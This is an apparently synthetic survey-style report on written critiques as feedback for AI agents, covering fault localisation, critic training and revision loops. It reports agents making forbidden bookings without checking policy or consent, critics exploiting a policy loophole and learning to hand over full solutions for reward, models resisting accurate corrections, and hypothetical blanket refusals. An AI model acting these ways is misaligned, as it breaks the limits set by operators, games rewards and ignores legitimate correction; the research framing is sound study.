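# Written critiques of agent failures as corrective feedback

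## What a critique says that a rejection does not

A written critique is feedback, in ordinary language, on a task that an AI agent got wrong. The critic who writes it may be a person, another language model, or the agent itself. Unlike a critique, a bare rejection, such as the word "incorrect", a label or a low score, conveys only that the result was wrong. An agent can read a critique and try the task again, a system can store it as a rule for later tasks, and developers can train the model on its content. In each case, the expectation is that an agent with information about its mistake will change the right thing and leave the rest alone.

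### Agents, trajectories and rewards

An agent here is a language model that acts over several turns by calling tools or sending messages. A tool is a function that looks something up or changes something, for instance in an airline's booking database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents, sets out the usual vocabulary. An action is a tool call or a message. An observation is whatever comes back, whether data, an error message or a reply from the customer. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including the task and every action and observation.

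A reward is a number that scores a run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of that test, uses a reward of 0 or 1, the product of two checks. One check compares the database at the end of the conversation with the single correct outcome, and the other looks for the required information in the agent's messages. This is fast and does not depend on a grader's taste, but the designers point out that an agent that acts without the customer's explicit consent breaks the policy and can still score 1.

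A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller body of examples. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: the model acts, a reward arrives, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that actions with better-than-expected rewards become more probable. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest of these algorithms, the update for an action *a* follows

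∇ log p(a) · (r − b)

where p(a) is the probability that the model gave to the action, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect. When a run has many actions and one reward at the end, the simplest version applies the same factor (r − b) to all of them. A run that scores 0 against a baseline of 0.5 gets −0.5 throughout, on the mistaken step and on the sensible ones alike. The difference emerges only over many runs, because the sensible steps also turn up in successes.

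The usual complaint against rewards as a teaching signal is that they don't explain what went wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a cake judge who likes the ganache, wants more cherries, and writes down "4/5". The post adds that a score for every step would help the baker find the bad step, but not learn what was wrong with it. *STRIDE* (2026) makes the same point more abstractly, noting that the mapping from a chain of reasoning to a number is many-to-one, so quite different errors can receive the same reward.

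### A ticket that allowed no changes

The rest of this report uses one invented run as an example. A customer with a basic economy ticket asks an airline's agent to move a Friday flight to Saturday. The agent looks up the reservation (step 1), searches for Saturday flights (step 2) and sends the customer two options (step 3). The customer picks the morning flight. The agent calls the tool that changes the booking (step 4) and sends a closing message (step 5). Changes aren't allowed on this fare, but the tool accepts the call.

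The situation is realistic. Under the airline policy that Yao and colleagues wrote for τ-bench, basic economy flights cannot be changed, but the booking tool does not enforce this rule, so the agent has to check it.

A reviewer who reads the trajectory finds five suspicious features:

- The agent did not check the fare rule.
- The agent did not ask the customer to confirm the change.
- The agent charged the card on file without asking which card to use.
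- A message gave a departure time in the wrong time zone.
- The closing reply was long.

The missing fare check, the missing confirmation and the card payment all belong to step 4, the turn in which the agent made the change. The time zone belongs to step 3 and the long reply to step 5.

Suppose the reviewer rejected the run only because of the missing fare check, and would have let the time zone and the long reply pass. At the invented airline, picking a flight counts as consent and the card on file is the default, although τ-bench's real policy also requires a confirmation and a question about payment. If the agent reacted to the rejection by no longer using the card on file, it would fix nothing and break something that worked.

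### Five things a critique can contain

Feedback on this run can have up to five parts.

| Part | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | whether the run failed | "This result is wrong." |
| Location | the step that went wrong | "The error is in step 4, where you changed the flight." |
| Fault | what was wrong there | "You did not check whether the fare allows changes." |
| Remedy | what to do instead | "Look up the fare rule first, and refuse if the fare forbids changes." |
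| Scope | the other cases to which this applies | "Do this before changing the flights on any ticket. Adding a bag does not need it." |

A bare rejection consists of the verdict alone. A critique contains the fault, and may add any of the others.

Earlier work divides feedback in similar ways. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) borrows from education research a division into feedback on current performance, explanation of past behaviour, and suggestions for future behaviour, which correspond roughly to verdict, fault and remedy. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) distinguishes hindsight ("You are getting too close to the enemy.") from foresight ("You should go right to get closer to the target."), which correspond to fault and remedy. For coding agents, the critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) checks a fixed list of error types and reports for each whether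 it found the error, the evidence, a recovery strategy and a verdict on the state of the task. None of these schemes has a separate category for scope.

In practice, feedback also often states a fault without a remedy. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers that offer tools to agents. Nearly all the messages gave the cause of the failure (such as "No authenticated session exists"), but only 949 gave a next step (such as "Call ticket_login first"). In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) varied the parts of the feedback in a text game and found that most of the benefit came from listing the valid alternatives, which is closest to a remedy.

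Two honest critics could agree that step 4 in the airline case was wrong and still recommend different remedies. Yao and colleagues present cancelling and rebooking as the proper alternative to a forbidden change. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, read a later version of the same policy and found no rule on whether an agent may reach a forbidden result through two permitted actions. Some agents in Cao's runs did this and others refused, and Cao counts both as defensible.

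### What each kind of feedback leaves open

The details in a critique narrow the possible causes of a rejection. Each of the five features either contributed to the rejection or did not, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. At least one feature must have contributed, so a bare rejection leaves 31 possible sets of features. If the reviewer adds that the failure was at step 4, only the three features of that turn remain, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 sets. If the reviewer names the missing fare check, one set remains.

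Rejections can convey the same information as a critique, given more runs. A yes-or-no verdict at best halves the number of candidates, so telling 31 sets apart takes at least five further verdicts. Five are enough if someone arranges five runs that each contain a different one of the five suspicious features and none of the others. Ordinary training doesn't arrange runs this way. Its runs differ in many ways at once, and the learner has no list of suspicious features to test. The Stanford post mentions hundreds or thousands of attempts.

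The count holds only under certain assumptions, and most of the later difficulties with critiques come from one of them failing.

The critique has to be true, because a false one narrows the search just as much. If the reviewer had blamed the missing confirmation, the number of sets would still have fallen from 31 to one, but the remaining set would have been the wrong one.

The agent has to understand a critique to benefit from its detail. For example, it must connect "check whether the fare allows changes" with a particular lookup at a particular moment, and a model too weak to do so gets no more from the critique than from a plain "no".

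The list of possible causes has to include the actual fault. For example, if the reservation tool had returned the wrong fare class in step 1, the agent could have checked the fare, found nothing wrong and made the same change. None of the 31 sets includes that cause.

The sharp numbers also depend on a less obvious condition, that the agent takes the critique as complete, although critics rarely write "and nothing else was wrong". If the agent allows for other faults, "you did not check the fare" leaves all 16 of the 31 sets that include the missing fare check. "The error is in step 4" leaves 28, because that many include at least one feature of that turn.

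The count may also exaggerate the agent's ignorance. An agent that has the airline's policy can reread it after a bare rejection and may well find the fare rule unaided. Xu and Wu's results give this some support. When the mistake was visible in the agent's own tool call, agents recovered about as often after "Operation failed." as after any fuller message. The text made a difference when the call did not show the cause, as with an expired login. So the 31 is an upper limit on the confusion, and a strong agent with good documents may start well below it.

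### What remains open after the fault

Naming the fault settles what went wrong in this run. It does not settle what the agent should do in the next one. "You did not check the fare rule" is compatible with at least these lessons:

- check the rule before changing a basic economy ticket;
- check the rule before changing any ticket;
- check the rule before taking any payment.

Each of these lessons would have prevented the mistake in step 4, so replaying that run cannot distinguish them. They would lead the agent to act differently on other requests. The lesson about basic economy is too narrow under τ-bench's policy, because changes to other fares are also restricted and may not alter the origin, destination or type of trip. The lesson about payments is too broad, because it would make the agent look up fare rules when a customer buys an extra bag. An agent might also conclude that basic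 economy tickets cannot be changed at all, and then refuse a cabin upgrade, which the policy allows on every fare.

Sometimes the critic does not know the scope either. The policy forbids flight changes in basic economy, but permits cabin upgrades from basic economy and flight changes in the higher cabins. Cao found that it does not specify whether an agent may upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight, and that GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 handled this inconsistently. On one task that depended on this question, the three models together matched the official answer in 1 of 12 runs, and on another in 6 of 12. When the benchmark's maintainers revised these tasks, they allowed upgrading first in one and refused it in the other. They did this by changing the customer's instructions and left the policy as it was. An agent that learned from a critique of only one of these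 tasks would learn a rule that the other contradicts.

### Earlier work on learning from written feedback

The idea is older than language-model agents. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, trained small question-answering networks on exchanges with a scripted teacher, whose replies ranged from "No, that's incorrect" to a hint, a supporting fact or the answer itself. In one method the network learned to predict the teacher's reply, which it could hardly do without some idea of the right answer. On questions about films, with training exchanges in which only one answer in a hundred was correct, this method reached 24% accuracy from yes-or-no replies, 33% from replies with a supporting fact, 42% from hints and 58% from replies that contained the answer. The last figure is weaker evidence for critiques than it looks, because in question answering, a correction that states the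 answer is the whole solution. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, used human teachers, who could see the correct answers and wrote free-form replies to 10,000 of a system's answers. Learning from a reward on every correct answer gave 37.5% accuracy, learning from the written replies gave 35.8%, and combining them gave 44.1%, so each evidently carried information that the other lacked.

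Large language models could read feedback without learning to do so from scratch. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) gave a model its own summary of a Reddit post and a written comment on it, had it produce 20 revisions, picked the one most similar to the comment, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. With 100 comments, the fine-tuned model's summaries won 51% of comparisons with human-written ones, give or take 5 points. Larger models did much better at a simpler task, removing specified words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, the next size down 8.7%, and the two smallest about 1%. The summary experiment was small. The researchers wrote the comments themselves and tested on 100 posts, whereas the follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023),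 used many annotators and 698 test samples. A survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, extends a term that Shinn and colleagues coined in 2023 for agents that reflect on their own failures to any method in which feedback in words shapes an agent's behaviour. It sorts the methods by when the feedback is used: in defining the task, during an attempt, or in training. It also lists as unsolved the question of when feedback in words makes learning more efficient.

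### The questions to test

For the airline agent, that question has two parts. The first is accuracy, which is whether the feedback repairs the fault, so that the agent checks the fare before it next changes a ticket. The second is narrowness, which is whether everything else stays as it was, including the card on file, the cabin upgrades and the extra bags. An agent that refused every request to change a flight would never repeat the mistake in step 4, but it would be useless to most of the airline's customers. The count of 31, 7 and 1 is a reason to expect critiques to beat rejections on both accuracy and narrowness, but it assumes an idealised reader, and only experiments with real agents can show whether they do.

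If the reviewer's critique wrongly blames the missing confirmation, the damage may end with one failed second attempt. But if a system stores the critique as a rule, or a developer trains the model on it, the agent may carry the error into bookings the reviewer never saw.

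## Finding the faulty step and writing the critique

Whether a critic identifies the right mistake depends partly on what the critic can see. In the airline run, the customer sees only the messages and gets the Saturday flight, so they have no reason to complain. A reviewer needs the full trajectory and the airline's policy to notice the missing fare check.

Developers differ in what they show a critic model. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its critic the finished run, the scoring criteria and the official score, and tells it to treat the score as final. *NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives its critic the recorded inputs and outputs of each part of the agent and a description of what the evaluator found wrong, but withholds the reference answer. The critic in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues,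 2026) advises an agent during a run, so it sees the steps so far but no outcome. Information that the critic sees but the agent does not, such as a reference answer or the grading rules, is called privileged information.

Many logs record each agent's outputs but not its inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a set of failed runs that includes both, and according to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), the full traces improved results by up to 76.5%.

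### Why the visible error is often not the cause

A reviewer who reads the airline run backwards starts with the closing message, which accurately confirms a change that the fare forbids. The error happened earlier, in step 4.

The cause can be even earlier. Suppose the agent had wrongly noted the ticket as standard economy after step 1, then checked the fare rule for standard economy in step 4. The forbidden change would still happen in step 4, but the mistake behind it would be in step 1. Advising the agent to "check the fare rule first" would not help, because it had already done so. *TelemetrySuffBench* names each stage of such a chain. Here the wrong note would be the origin, the check that relied on it the activation, the booking call the first visible deviation, the confirmation a downstream symptom, and the wrong database entry the final manifestation.

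*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a travel-planning system. At step 73, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. In later steps, the system planned around these figures and checked them several times. One check corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activity budget but left the hotel total unchanged. Across the 1,140 failed runs in the paper's collection, the faulty step came a median of 48 steps before the end.

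To say which step is the cause, researchers need a definition. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed one that much later work has adapted. Take a failed run τ, replace the mistake at step t with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones adjust. If the run would then succeed, the mistake is decisive. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one counts as the cause:

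t* = the smallest t for which τ fails and τ with step t corrected succeeds

In the airline run, the agent could have avoided the failure by checking the fare and refusing the change in step 4, or by refusing in step 3, before it offered any Saturday flights. Step 5 is not decisive because a better closing message would still leave the forbidden change in the database. The decisive step is step 3 if offering flights that the customer can't have is already a mistake, and step 4 if only the booking is. The annotator has to judge which, because the definition doesn't specify.

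Often the critic also has to compare two distant steps to notice an error. In the customer-service runs that *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined, 46.3% of the critical errors conflicted with something earlier in the run, and 52.4% conflicted with the task.

### How well models find the faulty step

The early reference point is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues built from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to name the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. They gave GPT-4o the logs in three ways: the whole log at once, one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or in halves, with the model choosing which half to search next. GPT-4o named the right agent most often when it read the whole log (53.5%) and the right step most often when it read one step at a time (14.2%). Averaged the same way, random guessing would have found the step about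 12% of the time, and reading the whole log found it about 9% of the time.

Giving GPT-4o the task's correct answer helped it identify the agent at fault in every comparison, but didn't always help it find the faulty step. When GPT-4o read step by step, its accuracy at finding the faulty step rose from 15.3% to 25.5% on automatically generated teams but fell from 8.8% to 7.0% on a hand-built one.

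Results on this benchmark have since improved a good deal. *FALAT* (2026) traces the dependencies between decisions, tool outputs and messages to separate the source of an error from the steps that carried it forward. Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose RCTA, which first summarises a long log to pick out candidate steps and retrieves their original text. It then looks up the instruction the acting agent received and checks whether the error was already in that instruction.

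| Test set | A model reading the whole log | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | 38.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 46.0% (FALAT) |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 18.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 29.1% (FALAT) |
| LongRCA Bench, all 1,140 runs | 7.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 24.1% (RCTA, same model) |
| LongRCA Bench, 200-run subset | 17.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 31.5% (RCTA with Kimi K3) |

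Runs in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps, against 22 in Who&When. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on both sets, accuracy at finding the faulty step fell from 30–36% on Who&When to 3–13% on LongRCA Bench, with FALAT lowest at 2.8%. The two sets also differ in their tasks, so length may not explain the whole drop. Even if a guess within five steps of the right one counts as correct, RCTA reaches only 37.4%. A critic that has to find the faulty step itself will therefore usually name the wrong one on long runs.

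Another way to get test cases is to break successful runs on purpose. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 failures made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping only the cases where this made the run fail, so the faulty step is known. But inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on labels from one part of this benchmark beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points by detecting where the agent's written reasoning stopped. Adding task-related reasoning after that point lowered their scores by up to 99 points. On AFTraj, a set that mixes inserted and natural errors, a classifier that reads a single turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 because it did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. High scores on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence that a critic can diagnose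 real failures. *CatchBench* (2026) lists several smaller collections of real failures from particular settings, including 204 failed runs by agents that operate a computer.

### Human critics

People find the task hard too. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had 22 graduate students in computer science label their runs. Two students who labelled the same run chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, and the team discarded 60 of 1,200 runs, including those that stayed ambiguous. A model's 24.1% looks less bad beside these figures, although agreement between two annotators is not the same measure as accuracy against a settled label.

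The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* agreed much more on customer-service runs from τ²-Bench than on longer coding runs. Their agreement scores were 0.91 and 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a case like the airline's is among the easier ones for a human reviewer.

Labelling this carefully is slow. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

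Ordinary users are a cheaper source of corrections than reviewers, but they see less of the run, have no labelling guidelines, and write to get their task done. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in chatbot conversation logs and tried to train on it. Training on what users wrote, and not only on the fact that they were dissatisfied, improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. In their subtitle, they call this feedback noisy as a learning signal. Users also do not object to mistakes that suit them, as the example of the airline's customer shows.

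### A critique record in full

A critic can write free text, but a system that has to process many critiques needs them in a fixed form. The agent in *NLPG* is a program made of modules that each do one job, such as writing a search query or composing the answer. After a failure, a critic model fills in a record with six fields. The right-hand column shows how the record might look for the airline run if one of that agent's modules handled bookings.

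| Field | Content | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | a short name for what went wrong | fare rule not checked before change |
| Responsible module | one of the modules that took part in the run | booking module |
| Critique | an explanation of the local problem | "The module changed a flight without checking whether the fare allows it." |
| Reusable instruction | one rule for future tasks | "Before changing a flight, look up the fare rule, and refuse if it forbids changes." |
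| Confidence | the critic's own estimate | 0.9 |
| Evidence | pointers to the parts of the record that support the diagnosis | fare class returned in step 1; booking call in step 4 |

The record has fields for location, fault and remedy but not for scope, so the scope depends on how the critic words the instruction and which module receives it. The prompt calls for reusable behaviour and forbids copying names, dates or answers from the task, which encourages general rules, but it has no instruction to state where a rule should stop applying.

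To find the responsible module, the critic works backwards through the run. It starts with the module that produced the final answer and looks at that module's input, output and context. It can then write a correction for this module, pass a more specific complaint to a module that supplied its input, or stop. It does the same at each earlier module, taking into account the complaints from later modules. It may blame only modules that appear in the record. In the version of the airline run with the wrong note, the critic could trace the error from the confirmation to the booking call, then to the reservation lookup.

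Several checks follow. A filter removes instructions that are empty, duplicate, too long, too specific, unsafe or that give away an answer. The system then groups matching corrections from different runs and ranks each group by

score = (runs that support the correction ÷ runs attributed to the module) × failure weight × confidence

The failure weight is 1 for a failed run, and the denominator is slightly more complicated when some records are missing. If 6 of 20 runs attributed to the booking module support the fare-check rule with confidence 0.9, the rule scores 0.27. The ranking favours common complaints over rare ones, but a misdiagnosis that the critic repeats will also score well, so the last check matters most. The system tries the new set of instructions on separate tasks and adopts it only if the gains and losses meet fixed limits.

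Checking the form of a critique does little to help identify the faulty step. RCTA, for example, checks that its output is complete and that the evidence it cites exists. These checks raised the share of usable outputs from 89% to 97%, but changed whether RCTA identified the right step in only 3 of 200 runs.

Liu and colleagues also measured how accurate the diagnoses were on IFBench, a test in which a program checks whether a response obeys instructions about its form, so the true fault is known. Of 98 diagnoses, 77.6% pointed to a constraint that the response had broken. The researchers then returned 91 failed responses, along with the diagnoses, to Qwen3-8B, the model that had written them. It repaired 8. When they also supplied the official names of the broken constraints and a checklist, it repaired 7. Better information about the fault did not help, so the main limit was evidently the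 model's ability to act on the critique.

### Training a critic

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early model trained to critique code. It found more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. Later work has tried two training signals: where the fault occurred and what effect the advice had.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer as an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. This training directly rewards the model for correctly locating the faulty step, but a person or another system has to supply the labels.

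Polezhaev and colleagues use the effect. Their method, Caddie, needs neither labelled steps nor model critiques to imitate. An agent with frozen weights starts a task, and the system stops it at a random step. The critic writes 16 different critiques of the run so far, each with an analysis and some advice. The agent then continues from the same point 16 times, once with each critique. A critique earns 1 if its continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, or −1 if it breaks the required format. The algorithm compares each reward R with the group:

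advantage = (R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 continuations succeed, the four critiques that led to them each get an advantage of about +1.7, and the other twelve each get about −0.6. The update changes only the critic's weights, making critiques like the successful four more probable.

The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter critics on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, and on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In the tests, the agent decided when to ask for advice, up to three times per run. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter agent.

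| Task | No critic | Same critic before training | Kimi K3 as critic | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, passages supplied | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | 10.4% | 16.1% | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| ALFWorld | 23.8% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 49.7% |

The small trained critic was far more useful on two of the three tasks than Kimi K3, a much stronger model that was only prompted to act as a critic. On the third task, the difference between them was within the margin of error. A critic trained on MuSiQue also helped somewhat on customer service, which it was not trained on. With a 27-billion-parameter agent, success rose from 50.3% to 58.1% on 40 retail tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on 20 airline tasks. The airline gain is within the noise, but Kimi K3's advice lowered airline success to 62.5%.

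In one airline task, a customer wanted to move a basic economy ticket to a cheaper flight. Caddie's critic advised upgrading the cabin first and changing the flight in a separate step, and the run counted as a success. Cao found that a version of the airline policy does not cover this manoeuvre. The case shows that an outcome reward favours advice that leads to the official result, whether or not the accompanying analysis is true.

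In the extreme case, instead of critiquing the agent's work, the critic writes out a whole solution for the agent to copy. Critics that Polezhaev and colleagues trained on self-contained mathematics problems began doing this after a few hundred training steps. The reward encourages it, because no advice can get a higher reward than a correct solution that the agent always copies. Critics have less opportunity to do this in tasks where the agent must still gather information.

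A trained critic may also work better with one agent than another. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the agent itself on MuSiQue, which raised its success rate with supplied passages to 49.7%. The older critic then added only 2.0 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9. But with Wikipedia search, the older critic added slightly more than the new one, 4.8 points compared with 3.7.

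Li and colleagues make this problem of stale advice their starting point, and train the critic and the agent together. The agent makes an attempt, and an external scorer gives it a score s between 0 and 1. The critic writes eight critiques, and the agent makes a new attempt with each, which receives a score s′. The agent's reward is s′. The critic's reward is

ln((1 − s + 0.1) ÷ (1 − s′ + 0.1))

This reward is positive when the score improves and negative when it drops, and it gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, whereas going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. Without this weighting, the critic would gain little reward for finding the last small flaw in a nearly correct run.

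The method was tested on online shopping, ALFWorld, simulated science experiments and question answering with search. With it, a 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 77.9 points, compared with 70.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic. The largest gain was on search, from 33.3 to 47.3. Training took 11% to 25% longer.

When Li and colleagues froze the critic and trained only the agent, the average fell to 69.5, slightly below the result with no critic. They take this as evidence that a fixed critic becomes outdated. But a critic frozen from the start has also never been trained for the task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being outdated from the effect of being untrained. The experiment with the retrained MuSiQue agent separates the two better, but its results were mixed.

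On the shopping task, the critiques became more specific as training went on. A separate model classified 62% of the early critiques as general guidance and 13% as precise. By the late phase, 9% were general guidance and 42% were precise. This happened even though the critic's prompt allowed only one or two high-level suggestions and prohibited references to details of the run.

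## Revising the same attempt after a critique

An accurate critique is only useful if the agent acts on it. The simplest way to find out whether it does is to place the critique in the agent's context, right after the failed attempt, and ask for another try. *Self-Refine* (2023) is the early form of this loop. It uses a single language model with no training. The model produces an attempt, gives feedback on it, and revises it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The last two steps repeat until the output meets a stopping condition. The loop suits drafts better than actions, because an action can change the state from which the next attempt starts. If the airline agent tried step 4 again, the ticket would already have been moved to Saturday.

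A later method in the same family shows how much the written critique contributes. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote eight solutions to a mathematics problem, critiqued and revised each one four times, and voted on the answer. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy on the MATH500 test to 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. When the model revised its solutions without critiquing them first, accuracy was still 55.6%. Across five tests and two models, the critique never added more than 7 points.

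That result may have occurred either because the model wrote poor critiques of its own work or because it wrote good ones and failed to use them. To tell which, researchers have to supply critiques they know to be correct.

### Feedback that lists every remaining fault

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested revision with a critic that makes no mistakes. Each task is to write a short text that follows rules a program can check. After each draft, the program reports every rule the draft still breaks, and it passes the draft only if all the rules are satisfied at once. The model has up to eight revisions and can see its earlier drafts and the reports on them.

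There are 480 cases in each of three families:

- **Exact length.** The text must have an exact number of words and keep certain words or phrases. The report gives the current count, the target, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrases.
- **Lexical.** Certain words must appear, stand at given positions, or end given sentences.
- **Compositional.** The text must have a set number of sentences, and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

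Each lexical and compositional case comes with a human-written answer that passes, so all of these cases can be passed. The researchers tested 19 models. The table covers eight of them and gives the percentage of cases each had passed by the end.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
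| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.6 | 35.4 | 69.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The best current models use the feedback to succeed nearly every time on these tasks. Only 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts passed on exact length, but 84.3% passed after three revisions and 99.6% after eight.

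Among weaker models, larger ones do not reliably revise better. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on average than the 70-billion-parameter version and much better than Qwen3 32B. RefineBench, a test that grades revisions against checklists, also found large differences between models.

To test whether models failed because they revised badly or because their first drafts were worse, the researchers gave different models the same first drafts on 240 exact-length cases. When revising GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM-4 9B succeeded 8.3% of the time. When revising Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time and GLM-4 9B succeeded 12.9% of the time. Llama led by at least 42 percentage points in all six comparisons of this kind, so the gap comes from how the models revise.

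### Requested edits and actual edits

Exact-length feedback also lets researchers measure a single revision. Jiang, Liu and colleagues changed only the target length for a fixed text, then compared the requested change with the one the model made. For example, if a draft has 120 words and the target is 100, a perfect reviser removes 20.

Each of the ten models in this experiment had a characteristic pattern of revision that held up on new texts. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when asked to shorten a text and to add too little when asked to lengthen it. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change in length was zero for every request between cutting 10 words and adding 20. Post-training changed these patterns, but not always for the better. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B barely responded to many requests to cut, and instruction tuning largely fixed this. In Qwen3 8B, tuning led to fewer revisions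 that increased the length error, but more that left the length unchanged.

Gemma 2 9B's median edits were fairly close to the requested ones, but it passed only 29.6% of the exact-length cases, where a near miss counts as a failure.

The model submitted the same draft more than once in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. The last three drafts were identical in roughly half of the failed exact-length and lexical runs and in 71.2% of the failed compositional runs. Among exact-length runs that had not succeeded after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts had much lower odds of succeeding later, even after the researchers adjusted for how far the draft was from the target. The researchers continued 144 failed runs up to revision 32, and only 12 succeeded.

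Earlier drafts in the context influence what a model writes next, but removing them does not give it the ability to carry out the correction. The researchers took exact-length runs that had begun to repeat and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and the report on it. The share of runs in which the next draft was new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points to 8.3% for GLM. In some other combinations of model and task, deleting the history made repetition more common.

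### Critiques written with the answer in view

Acting on a critique of a proof or a scientific argument may take much more understanding than adding six words. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this harder kind of revision. A model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. A filter masked any appearance of the final answer in the critique. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all earlier attempts and critiques in its context.

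The models included Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Their accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared it with the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below this ceiling on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

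The critiques helped. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with them, 26.7 points more than with the bare rejection "The answer is wrong!". But models also missed corrections they could have made without a critique. MMLU questions have four options, so a model can find the answer by elimination after three different options are rejected, yet models often kept returning to the same one or two.

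To find out why errors remained, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude 3.7 never got right. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these errors to "feedback resistance", meaning that the critique was clear and accurate but the model did not use it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of these labels. Most of the other errors came from faulty critiques.

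Despite its name, the "resistance" category also includes models that could not do what the critique asked. In a multiplication task with made-up arithmetic rules, no model got above 20%, which looks more like inability than stubbornness. Another experiment suggests that both play a part. The researchers sampled 25 answers per round from the Llama 4 models and discarded those that had already proved wrong. Accuracy rose, so some of the problem was repetition, but it still fell short of the ceiling. The researchers found no link with the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps that explained the failures.

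Only wrong answers went back to the models in this experiment, so it cannot detect false flips, in which a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one after feedback.

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind later found the same limitation in newer models. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, they paired Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 with a teacher model that had access to the reference solution or the results of hidden tests. The teacher revealed the answer in only about 0.3% of cases. GPT-5 generally improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all the models still failed to solve many problems after several rounds. In one example, the teacher told Gemini 2.5 Flash which assumption in its solution of an equation was wrong, but the model defended its answer and repeated it. After a second, more detailed critique, it gave the same answer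 again, this time without any reasoning.

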